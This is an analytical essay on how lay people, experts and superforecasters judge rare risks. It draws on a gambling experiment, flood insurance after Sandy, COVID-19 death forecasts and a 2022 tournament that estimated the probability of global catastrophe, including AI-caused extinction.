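People can overestimate the probability of a loss and still act as if it were unlikely. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) asked 24 students to choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options lost 3 points a round on average. During the last 50 rounds, the students also estimated the chance that the large loss would come next. Their estimates averaged 27%, which would make the gamble's average loss 5.4 points a round, but they chose it 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 both overestimated the chance of the large loss and underweighted it in their choices.

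Just after a large loss, the students thought another one was less likely but became warier of the gamble. Barron and Yechiam looked for the same pattern among 85 Israeli students who had lived through a period of suicide bombings. One group said they were more cautious on the day after a fatal attack than after a day without one, and the other group thought another attack was less likely on the day after a fatal attack. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two groups answered different questions from memory.

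Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same overall pattern in three experiments but concluded that people's choices mostly followed their beliefs. Many participants wrongly thought that the losses came in a predictable sequence, and they took the gamble except when they thought a loss was due. For 83% of participants, the higher they estimated the chance of a loss on a round, the less likely they were to gamble on it.

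A calculation shows how this removes the apparent contradiction. With the stakes Barron and Yechiam used, the gamble is worth taking whenever the chance of the large loss is below 15%. Suppose someone puts the chance at 10% in 80 rounds out of 100, and at 95% in the other 20. Each of her choices fits her belief at the time, yet her estimates average 27% and she takes the gamble in 80% of rounds, exactly as the students did on average.

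Real participants were less consistent than that, but they remembered the past well. When asked afterwards how often they had seen the large loss, they said about 15 times on average, and the correct number was 18. They seem to have known roughly how often losses happened but made mistakes because they tried to predict the next one. Paying people for accurate estimates improved their estimates.

The flood surveys don't fully fit this pattern. New Yorkers who had experienced more floods gave higher probabilities of another flood, whereas the students lowered their estimates after a loss. People learn something about where they live from a storm, but once they know the fixed odds of a button in an experiment, they learn nothing more by pressing it.

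### Why few households had flood insurance

When Sandy struck, only about 20% of households in the area it flooded had flood insurance. Prospect theory predicts wider coverage, because people who overweight a small chance of a large loss in their decisions should be eager to insure against it, and more eager still if they also overestimate the probability.

Botzen and colleagues think that underestimating damage is part of the explanation, although more of their respondents overestimated the expected loss than underestimated it. The expected loss isn't enough to decide whether to buy insurance, because insurance is most valuable against losses that people can't afford. Suppose a flood has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100,000 of damage, but a homeowner with $20,000 in savings believes it has a 10% chance of causing $10,000. She has the expected loss right, at $1,000 a year, but she thinks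 she could pay for a flood herself, so she may see no need for a policy. A real flood would leave her $80,000 short.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not compare the beliefs of insured and uninsured people. They also measured beliefs after Sandy, while the 20% figure describes policies held before it. They knew of no survey of New Yorkers' beliefs about floods from before 2011. If people had mostly learned from years without floods, many may have underestimated the probability of a flood when they decided not to insure. That would fit earlier research, which found that many American homeowners cancel their flood policies after several years without a flood.

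Other people may not weigh the risk at all. In the New York survey, 28% said the chance of a flood was too low to be concerned about, and this answer had no significant relation to the risk in the storm model. Barberis also notes that people may leave an event out of a decision if they think it is improbable enough. A person can therefore overweight the chance of a burst pipe and so choose a low deductible on her home insurance, yet ignore floods.

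People may go without flood insurance for reasons unrelated to how they judge the risk. It can be too expensive for poorer households, and after concerns about affordability, Congress partly repealed a 2012 law that moved premiums closer to the true risk. Finding out about a policy also takes time. On the other hand, homeowners in the 1-in-100 zone with federally backed mortgages have to buy flood insurance, so some of the 20% may not have bought it by choice. The 20% figure also covers all households in the area, while the survey covered only owners of houses with a ground floor. Low take-up is therefore weak evidence about what people believed.

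Botzen and colleagues recommend telling homeowners that a 1% yearly risk means a more than 1 in 5 chance of a flood over 25 years, which might persuade people who dismiss floods as too unlikely to matter. But half of their respondents already overestimated the probability. Those people would learn more from an estimate of the repair bill, which FEMA's maps did not give.

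## Expert and lay forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic

The flood surveys compared homeowners' judgments with a computer model and a legal standard. COVID-19 allowed a more direct comparison, because experts and lay people forecast the same death toll in the same week and officials then counted the deaths. Several scholars in this debate also disagreed about the pandemic before anyone knew how it would end.

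### The dispute of early 2020

In *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, dated 26 January, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) called for drastic limits on travel and social contact. They wrote that reducing travel "will cost something", but failing to do so "will eventually cost everything". They argued that epidemics now spread faster than historical records suggest, because people travel more. They also thought that early estimates of how many people each case infects tend to be too low, because a few "superspreaders" cause much of the transmission and a small sample can easily miss them. They believed nearly all the unknowns could only make matters worse, so governments should act before they had good data.

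Sunstein took the opposite view in a Bloomberg Opinion column on 28 February, writing that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He blamed probability neglect and cited an experiment in which the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. He thought most people in North America and Europe had little reason to worry about catching the virus at that point.

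Sunstein began the column by admitting that "no one can specify the magnitude of the threat". A writer for the website UnHerd asked how Sunstein could then know that people were exaggerating it. Sunstein had a partial defence, since he was writing about each reader's personal risk "as of now", but the number of infections in February was a poor guide to the risk in April.

Gigerenzer published *Why What Does Not Kill Us Makes Us Panic* on 12 March, the day after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. He asked, "Why are we more scared of what is less likely to kill us?" and attributed the fear to dread of events that kill many people at once. He gave the 2009 swine flu as an example of an earlier overreaction, when the British government predicted up to 65,000 deaths and fewer than 500 people in Britain died. But he also wrote that "we will know only in hindsight whether we overreacted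 or underreacted".

Both men soon took the virus more seriously. On 26 March, in *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, Sunstein supported expensive precautions. He cited an estimate that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths, a benefit worth more than $8 trillion. He relied on cost-benefit analysis and still rejected the precautionary principle. By the middle of the year, Gigerenzer was calling COVID-19 "a serious threat" in *Fear is a poor basis for decision-making* (2020), an interview with Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. He still thought fear could do harm. German hospitals were seeing a quarter fewer stroke patients and a third fewer heart attack patients, perhaps because people were afraid to go in.

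### What one pandemic can show

Norman and his co-authors were right that this outbreak was dangerous. That is much weaker evidence for their general rule, which is to act drastically and early against any new virus that might spread this way. Suppose that early action costs $50 billion per outbreak and prevents a loss of $5 trillion whenever a pandemic would otherwise have followed. The rule then pays for itself if more than one outbreak in 100 would have become a pandemic. COVID-19 shows that the share isn't zero, but to estimate it, someone would also have to count the outbreaks that died out. (Norman and his co-authors would reject this calculation, because they think cost-benefit analysis breaks down when humanity's survival is at stake.)

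They also worded their warning so that a mild outcome couldn't refute it, writing that inaction would mean losing everything, "if not from this event, then one in the future". The severity of COVID-19 is therefore at most weak evidence for the warning.

Taleb accepts this limit in principle. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that one successful prediction can't validate a theory, although one extreme event can refute a theory that ruled it out. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and his colleagues later challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategies. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that it is "highly unscientific to use a single track record to make any general claim". By that standard, being right about COVID-19 also proves little.

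The swine flu forecast doesn't prove much for Gigerenzer either. Most outcomes of a fat-tailed hazard fall below its average, so an adviser who always forecast the correct average would usually look alarmist. But the forecast does count against the scientists because, according to Gigerenzer, they gave a range of 3,000 to 510,000 deaths and the true toll was below it.

Everyone in this dispute was a scholar or a professional commentator, so it can't show whether ordinary people judged the danger better than experts. Testing that requires asking both groups for numerical estimates.

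### Forecasts from one week in April

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports forecasts by 140 British experts and 2,086 British lay people, nearly all of whom answered between 7 and 12 April 2020. Participants made four forecasts for the end of the year, and for each one they gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. The researchers separately analysed the 524 lay people who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

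The table gives each group's median forecast, followed by the share of people whose range contained the true value.

| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Estimated true value | Experts | Numerate lay people | All lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
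| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

A well-calibrated person's ranges should have contained about three of the four true values. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, compared with 0.7 for numerate lay people and 0.5 for all lay people. The experts were overconfident, as experts in other fields have been, but the lay people were much more overconfident. The experts still did better after Recchia and colleagues adjusted for age and gender.

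The gap between experts and lay people was narrowest for deaths. The typical expert was wrong by a factor of 2.5, the typical numerate lay person by 3.3 and the typical lay person by 3.8. The difference in proportional error between the experts and the numerate lay people was small enough to be due to chance.

Everyone gave a single best estimate before giving a range, which tends to keep ranges too close to that estimate. This may have made both groups look more overconfident than they were, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference between them.

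Experts sometimes predict too many deaths rather than too few. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published predictions for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% of forecasts were within 50% of the actual death toll. Most were too high, and four of seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred.

### Too deadly and too small

Lay people's median estimate of COVID-19's fatality rate among infected people in Britain was more than three times too high, while their median estimate of infections was about 25 times too low. The second error was larger, so they expected only about a quarter of the deaths that occurred. These answers fit well with Taleb's pattern, in which people overestimate the probability and underestimate the loss, if the probability is an infected person's chance of dying and the loss is the national death toll.

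Mistaking confirmed cases for all infections could have produced both errors. Early in the pandemic, laboratories confirmed only a small share of infections. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, American experts whom McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed that spring put the share in the United States at between 6 and 16%. Someone who made this mistake would estimate far too few infections and, after dividing deaths by that number, a far too high fatality rate. Recchia and colleagues suggest that their experts may have done well on the fatality questions because they had seen early estimates of the rate. If so, much of the experts' lead on those questions came from better information and is little evidence of how well they handle uncertainty.

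Rapid growth probably explains why lay people forecast too few deaths, which that confusion can't explain. In a German survey by Glöckner and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues describe, lay people in mid-March forecast the country's deaths by the end of the year. The actual toll passed their median forecast 16 days after they made it. Deaths that double every three days grow about 40-fold in 16 days, so a forecast can seem high when someone makes it and be too low within weeks.

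Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo add that uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected number of deaths. Deaths that grow at a continuous rate of 10% a day multiply 20-fold in 30 days. If the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, they multiply either 4.5-fold or 90-fold, for an average of 47-fold. A forecast based only on the middle rate of 10% is therefore less than half that average.

The British answers don't support Sunstein's claim that people exaggerated their personal risk. In a country of 67 million, 20,000 deaths implies about a 1 in 3,350 chance of dying for the average person, while the actual toll works out at about 1 in 890. But a German survey that asked about personal risk directly gave the opposite result. Between April and July 2020, adults put their own chance of becoming critically ill with COVID-19 within a year at 26% on average. *Perceived risks of COVID-19 in early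 phase of the pandemic* roughly estimates the actual risk at 0.4%, based on four life-threatening illnesses for every death.

Precautions reduced the actual risk, but not by enough to explain a gap that large. With the British fatality rate and the same four-to-one ratio, only about 5% of people would have become critically ill even if everyone had caught the virus. Some respondents may have answered 50% to mean that they had no idea, and a minority of very high answers would pull up the average. As with the surveys on causes of death, the form of the question seems to matter a great deal, since people appeared to greatly overestimate the risk when asked for a percentage but underestimate it when asked for a national count.

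The two kinds of risk also call for different responses. In 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that, in 17 of 24 badly affected areas, the average daily risk of dying from COVID-19 for people under 65 equalled that of driving between 13 and 101 miles a day. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo dispute the figure, but their main objection is that COVID-19, unlike a car accident, is contagious. Taleb makes the same objection to comparing Ebola with diabetes. A young person with little to fear from the virus can still pass it on to others. So a public that overrated the danger to each patient and underrated the spread misjudged the risk that mattered most for policy.

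### Who counted as an expert, and what counted as true

Recchia and colleagues defined experts broadly, as people in occupations that journalists were asking for predictions at the time. The 140 experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, with some people in more than one category. They were recruited through social media, so they aren't a representative sample of their professions, and they may have included few or no government advisers. Recchia and colleagues argue that a stricter choice of experts would probably have widened the gap, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from their data.

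After the researchers removed blank and unusable responses, they had 405 best estimates from experts out of a possible 560, or 72%, compared with 91% for lay people. This could have made the experts look better informed than they were as a group, if those who skipped a question were the ones who knew least about it. Some lay people found the instructions hard to follow, so the researchers based their main comparison on the numerate group.

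Only the death toll was a direct count, and it depended on defining COVID-19 deaths as those within 28 days of a positive test. For the other three questions, the researchers relied on fatality rates that a team at Imperial College London had estimated in October 2020. They calculated infections by dividing deaths by the British rate, so an error in that rate would affect two answers.

The lay forecasts would still be inaccurate even if the estimate of 11.8 deaths per 1,000 infections were far off. If the true rate was 20, there were about 3.8 million infections, and the lay median was still 15 times too low. If the rate was 8, there were about 9.4 million, and lay people were even further off on both questions. The experts' scores depend more on the true rate. At a rate of 20, their median of 4 million infections would have been almost exactly right, but their fatality estimate would have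 been less than half the true figure.

### American modellers in the first months

McAndrew and Reich studied a more specialised group. Between February and May 2020 they ran 13 surveys of researchers who build or interpret models of infectious disease. Altogether 41 people took part, about 19 in each survey. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities.

The experts took the possibility of an extreme death toll seriously. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, their combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a 46% chance of more than 250,000. The eventual count was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000 deaths.

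The combined ranges for deaths contained the final count in all five surveys that asked about it, but they were very wide, and the medians were too low each time. The modellers also forecast how many cases officials would have reported by the end of each week. Their combined 90% ranges contained the reported number all 13 times, which McAndrew and Reich say may mean the ranges were too wide. In the first four surveys, the medians averaged 51% below the reported number.

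Recchia and colleagues describe the same surveys less favourably. On 16 and 17 March, the experts' combined 80% range for reported cases on 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500. The actual number was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 respondents had thought possible. Both accounts can be right, because the 13 successful forecasts were 90% ranges for the end of the same week, while this one was an 80% range for almost two weeks ahead.

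The modellers did much better as a group than as individuals. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert's forecast of weekly cases scored worse than a forecast that spread the probability evenly between the lowest and highest figures any expert gave. A single modeller asked in early March would probably have given a confident answer that was too low.

These surveys included no lay people. In early May, however, McAndrew and Reich collected forecasts from Metaculus, a website where members of the public make predictions. According to Recchia and colleagues, its users' median forecast of American deaths in 2020 was 197,000, while the experts' was 256,000. The users' 80% range, from 120,000 to 460,000, was less than a third as wide as the experts' and still contained the final toll.

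### A forecasting contest in 2021

Non-experts came much closer to experts in a contest that Bosse, Abbott and colleagues ran between May and August 2021 (*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, 2024). Each week, participants forecast British cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Of the 90 participants, 21 described themselves as experts, meaning they had professional experience in infectious disease modelling or a related field. The researchers combined each group's weekly forecasts by taking medians. The table shows how often the combined forecast ranges for two weeks ahead contained the true number.

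| Range | Hits expected in 13 weeks | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 50% range | 6.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Cases, 90% range | 11.7 | 10 | 7 |
| Deaths, 50% range | 6.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Deaths, 90% range | 11.7 | 10 | 10 |

The experts did better on cases, but by only two or three weeks out of 13, and neighbouring weeks were not independent because they belonged to the same wave of infections. For deaths, experts did better when Bosse and colleagues measured errors in numbers of deaths, but non-experts did better when errors were measured proportionally.

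The non-experts had advantages that the British public lacked in April 2020. They had chosen to enter a forecasting contest, the website showed them recent data, and they got weekly feedback. They also forecast weeks ahead instead of months. Most participants entered only once, and the study's authors submitted 22% of the forecasts. The contest therefore suggests that interested amateurs with good data can approach the experts' accuracy over short periods, but it doesn't show what most people believed.

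### Whether these forecasts tested judgement of tails

By April 2020 the rare event had already happened, and respondents to the British survey estimated how large it would become. They were not asked for the chance of a pandemic in a given year or the chance that half a million people in Britain would die. A 75% range should miss the true value a quarter of the time, so it tests how well people allow for fairly ordinary surprises. The American modellers' forecast in mid-March came closer to a test of tail risk, because it concerned a death toll more than 2,500 times the toll at the time. But it covered a single epidemic, and there was no lay group for comparison.

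The thousands of British answers also all concerned one country in one year. If the epidemic there had ended with 20,000 deaths, the lay median would have been exactly right and the experts' median 50% too high. The death toll depended partly on restrictions that the government had yet to impose or lift, and forecasts themselves can change what people do. The fatality rate depended less on such decisions, so the experts' lead on that question is better evidence of superior knowledge than their small lead on deaths.

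Judging the tail risk of pandemics requires knowing how they vary in size. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths in major epidemics over about 2,500 years and found an extremely fat tail. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reports that a power law with an exponent of 0.344 fits the largest of their 72 epidemics, but that a log-normal curve, whose tail is thinner, fits nearly as well. An epidemic that kills more than 33,000 people has about a 6% chance of killing more than 100 million under the power law, and a little under 3% under the log-normal curve. Since specialists can't settle which curve is right using data from 72 epidemics, a forecast of British deaths in 2020 can't show whether experts or lay people understand the tail better.

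## Public, expert and superforecaster estimates of global catastrophe

Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction against earlier cases, whereas pandemic researchers can at least count the deaths in past pandemics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from experts, superforecasters (people who had forecast well in the past) and the public.

### The tournament of 2022

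Between June and October, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on short-run questions. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological threats, 9 in climate, and 15 in long-run risks to humanity in general. Participants made their first forecasts privately and then debated them online. The organisers paid prizes to those whose comments and explanations their teammates found most useful.

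The researchers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the institute's research director about the results. The table gives the median estimates.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
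| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI specialists) | 0.38% |

Participants considered several causes of catastrophe, including AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and natural disasters. Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100.

The medians also suggest that experts and superforecasters have different beliefs about the shape of the tail. Extinction would kill ten times as many people as the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe. The experts' median probability of extinction is 30% of their median probability of catastrophe, while for superforecasters the share is 11%. If deaths followed a power law, those shares would correspond to tail exponents of about 0.5 and 1. The experts' implied exponent is close to the 0.53 that Clauset and colleagues found for wars. This comparison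 is rough because the medians come from separate questions and killing the last survivors may be much harder than any smooth curve implies.

Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom treat extinction as a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who think extinction very unlikely rarely make a career of studying it, so the experts may have been more worried than their knowledge alone would justify. But 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to such risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters, so the superforecasters may have missed real dangers.

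*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters argued for months without materially changing each other's views. In one exchange, an expert relied on a figure from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The AI specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI did fall from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points shrank by about half, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger thinks news about AI during those months may have contributed to the change.

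### Two answers from the same people

The institute also surveyed several hundred college graduates, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first thought was that the researchers could have skipped the tournament and "just asked random people on the internet".

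The researchers then asked the same people again, but first showed them eight or ten events with known low probabilities, and asked for odds instead of percentages. The median estimate of the probability of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The first of these changes is a factor of 750,000. With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government that accepted the 5% estimate would make preventing extinction one of its main tasks, while one that accepted the lower estimate would have more reason to worry about road safety. The wording of questions about disease also changed people's estimates of death rates, but only by a factor of about a hundred.

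Both answers are open to doubt. Karger suspects that many people don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000 when they mean that something is very unlikely. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. But the much lower estimates may have come from the example probabilities. When the researchers removed the lowest ones from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained.

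If the risk stayed constant, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 would mean that humanity lasts about 1,500 more years on average. A chance of 1 in 15 million would mean that it lasts more than a billion years, roughly a thousand times as long as a typical mammal species. It seems unlikely that many respondents believed humanity would last for either length of time.

Because these people stated two levels of confidence in the same event, asking whether they are calibrated makes little sense without specifying how they were asked. Researchers can test whether a particular format makes answers more accurate for events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Karger describes an experiment of this kind, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats did better than others among the first few hundred participants. But a format can't supply knowledge that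 nobody has, so one that improves people's answers about bee stings may not improve their answers about extinction.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Experts who had thought about extinction for years would probably change their answers less than the public did, and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If the second format lowered the experts' 6% by a factor of a thousand, their estimate would be about 1 in 17,000. Without that test, the similarity between the public's 5% and the experts' 6% is poor evidence that the two groups believe the same thing.

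### Scoring the first 38 questions

The tournament also included questions about nearer events, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, covering weapons, energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

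Both groups were surprised by AI. The next table shows the probability they had given to what actually happened on four tests.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

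AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given low probabilities to all four results, so they had probably underestimated how fast AI was improving, and by more than the experts had. One surprise would prove little, and the four results are not independent evidence, because progress on one test of AI is related to progress on the others.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more than the superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

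Members of the public did far worse than either group. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is the clearest evidence in the study that experts forecast better than lay people, but it may exaggerate the difference in ability. Tournament participants had months to work on their forecasts and could argue with colleagues and win prizes, whereas the public answered a survey. The institute's summary also doesn't break down the public's score by question, so it is unclear whether they were worse on every subject or made a few very large errors.

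Individual participants, including the experts, did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This makes the scores a poor test of how well people judge tail risks. A rule that always predicts no disaster will usually score well until one occurs, and someone who never considered a disaster can score as well as someone who correctly judged it unlikely.

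Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was also nearly uncorrelated with their estimates of each of the various long-run risks. The public's poor score is therefore weak evidence that their 5% estimate for extinction is worse than the other groups' estimates. The lack of correlation isn't evidence that the public's estimate is as good, though, because it was measured among tournament participants, nearly all of whom forecast better than the public.

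Experts and superforecasters may also differ more on long-range questions than on short-range ones. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, points to evidence from geopolitics against the common beliefs that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists and that forecasts become less accurate over longer time horizons.

More recent comparisons between experts and the public mostly concern AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a three-year panel in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the eighth round, all three groups forecast AI's long-term capabilities and effects (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), but most of those answers can't be scored for years. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the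 Economic Effects of AI* (2026) found that experts strongly preferred targeted policies such as retraining workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. This difference in policy preferences doesn't show which group judges the risks better.

### Why rare forecasts are hard to score

An event with a 1% chance each year, like the disaster in the invented hazard B, has a 37% chance of not happening in a century, so a century without the event is no reason to reject the 1% estimate. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1% or more with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without the event, because at 1% a year the chance of no event stays above 5% until then. The number of years needed is roughly 3 divided by the yearly probability.

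| Yearly probability | Chance of a century without the event | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 30,000 |

These calculations assume that the risk stays the same, which it won't over thousands of years. They also show how little people can learn from the absence of a large nuclear war since 1945. Eighty years without one rule out only yearly risks above about 3.7%, and a yearly risk of 3.7% would make such a war almost certain by 2100. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write in *False Dichotomy Alert* that nobody will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war.

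Waiting until 2100 would not settle the tournament's main disagreement either. The experts gave an 80% chance of no catastrophe by then and the superforecasters gave 91%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.14 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the experts by about 2.2 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still far from decisive, and nobody could score the forecasts if it caused human extinction.

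Researchers have tried to find earlier events that would show who is right. In a later project that Rodriguez and Harris discuss with Karger, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent 50 to 100 hours each on the question. One group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the other at 0.1%. They looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds, but the best one they found could be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups disagreed more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would. For a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, the first group gave a 40% chance and the second gave 30%.

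Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters earn points for predicting one another's estimates rather than the outcome. This gives them a reason to think carefully about a question that can't be settled for decades. But if all the forecasters share a mistake, the method rewards them for it, because it measures how well they understand skilled opinion and not whether that opinion is correct.

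### Taleb against the tournaments

Taleb objects to any use of forecasting tournaments for extreme risks. In a 2020 paper on pandemics, he and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" that presents contests about yes-or-no questions as a way to assess tails. They accept that forecasters can estimate the chance that a fat-tailed quantity will pass a threshold, and that Brier scores suit such questions. But because these probabilities leave out the size of the loss, Taleb and his colleagues consider them "essentially useless" for managing risk.

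Taleb and colleagues recommend extreme value theory instead, which uses the largest observed events to estimate how likely larger ones are. Dutch engineers use it to design dikes. To show that the method works with missing data, they drew nine random sets of 30 epidemics from their list of 72 and found similar tail exponents each time. This is a good reply to the objection that historians have missed some epidemics, but it doesn't help if the records all exaggerate large death tolls or if future epidemics behave differently from past ones.

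Tetlock and colleagues reply that they never meant their tournaments to test forecasts of tail risks. American intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' forecasts of near-term events. The organisers chose questions to which experts gave a probability between 10% and 90%, so that forecasters would get quick and useful feedback. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the average Brier scores of Tetlock's team were between 25% and 70% lower than those of competing groups.

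They also concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and perhaps not at all for the rarest. Nobody had tested superforecasters on tail risks, so neither side knew how rare an event had to be before the methods stopped helping.

Tetlock and colleagues see accurate forecasting and precaution as complementary. Any warning system has to trade missed threats against false alarms. More accurate forecasters can catch the same number of real threats with fewer false alarms, while a society's caution determines how many false alarms it will accept. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical figures based roughly on earlier forecasting tournaments.

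| Share of real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The superforecasters' advantage shrinks as people become more cautious, and it helps less when real threats are rare. Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible threats is real and that superforecasters and ordinary forecasters both catch half of the real ones. About 1 in 320 of the superforecasters' warnings would then be genuine, compared with 1 in 620 from ordinary forecasters. Superforecasters would halve the number of wasted precautions, but nearly all their warnings would still be false. This assumes that they would judge rare threats as well as common ones, which Tetlock and colleagues themselves doubt.

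Tetlock and colleagues argue more convincingly that precaution also depends on probabilities. Taleb and colleagues had conceded that some claims about risk are frivolous, and had limited their call for precaution to fat-tailed processes in which harm multiplies, as in an epidemic. Tetlock and colleagues ask how improbable a disaster story has to be before even Taleb would ignore it. Without such a threshold, anyone could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider by inventing a frightening enough story about them. Taleb's rule works well for infectious diseases, which everyone agrees can multiply. But people often disagree about whether the harm from a new technology would multiply, so they have to judge how likely that is.

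In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues deny that the two approaches are complementary. They point out that when a distribution becomes more skewed, events above a threshold can become rarer while the expected loss from them grows, so a forecaster who tracks only the probability will think that things are getting safer. They also present a new result about errors. If the tail follows a power law, the size of disaster that has a probability P of being exceeded is

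K = L × P^(−1/α)

where L is a constant that sets the scale and α is the tail exponent. Suppose a planner wants to prepare for a disaster with a 1% chance of being exceeded, but by mistake prepares for one with a 2% chance. The planned-for disaster will be too small by a factor of 2^(1/α). With an exponent of 3, that factor is only 1.26, but with the 0.344 estimated for epidemics it is 7.5. If the probability itself is uncertain and could be very close to zero, the average of K can even be infinite.

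Taleb's objection to yes-or-no forecasts matters to someone deciding how high to build a dike or how many hospital beds to provide. It matters much less to someone estimating the chance of an event whose size is fixed, such as human extinction, which would kill everyone. The death toll in the tournament's catastrophe question can vary, but only within limits, since a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity can be at most ten times worse than that threshold. The objection is therefore weakest for the most extreme outcomes, although it still applies to questions such as whether a war will begin. People who also count the loss of future generations would disagree, because they consider the size of the loss uncertain too.

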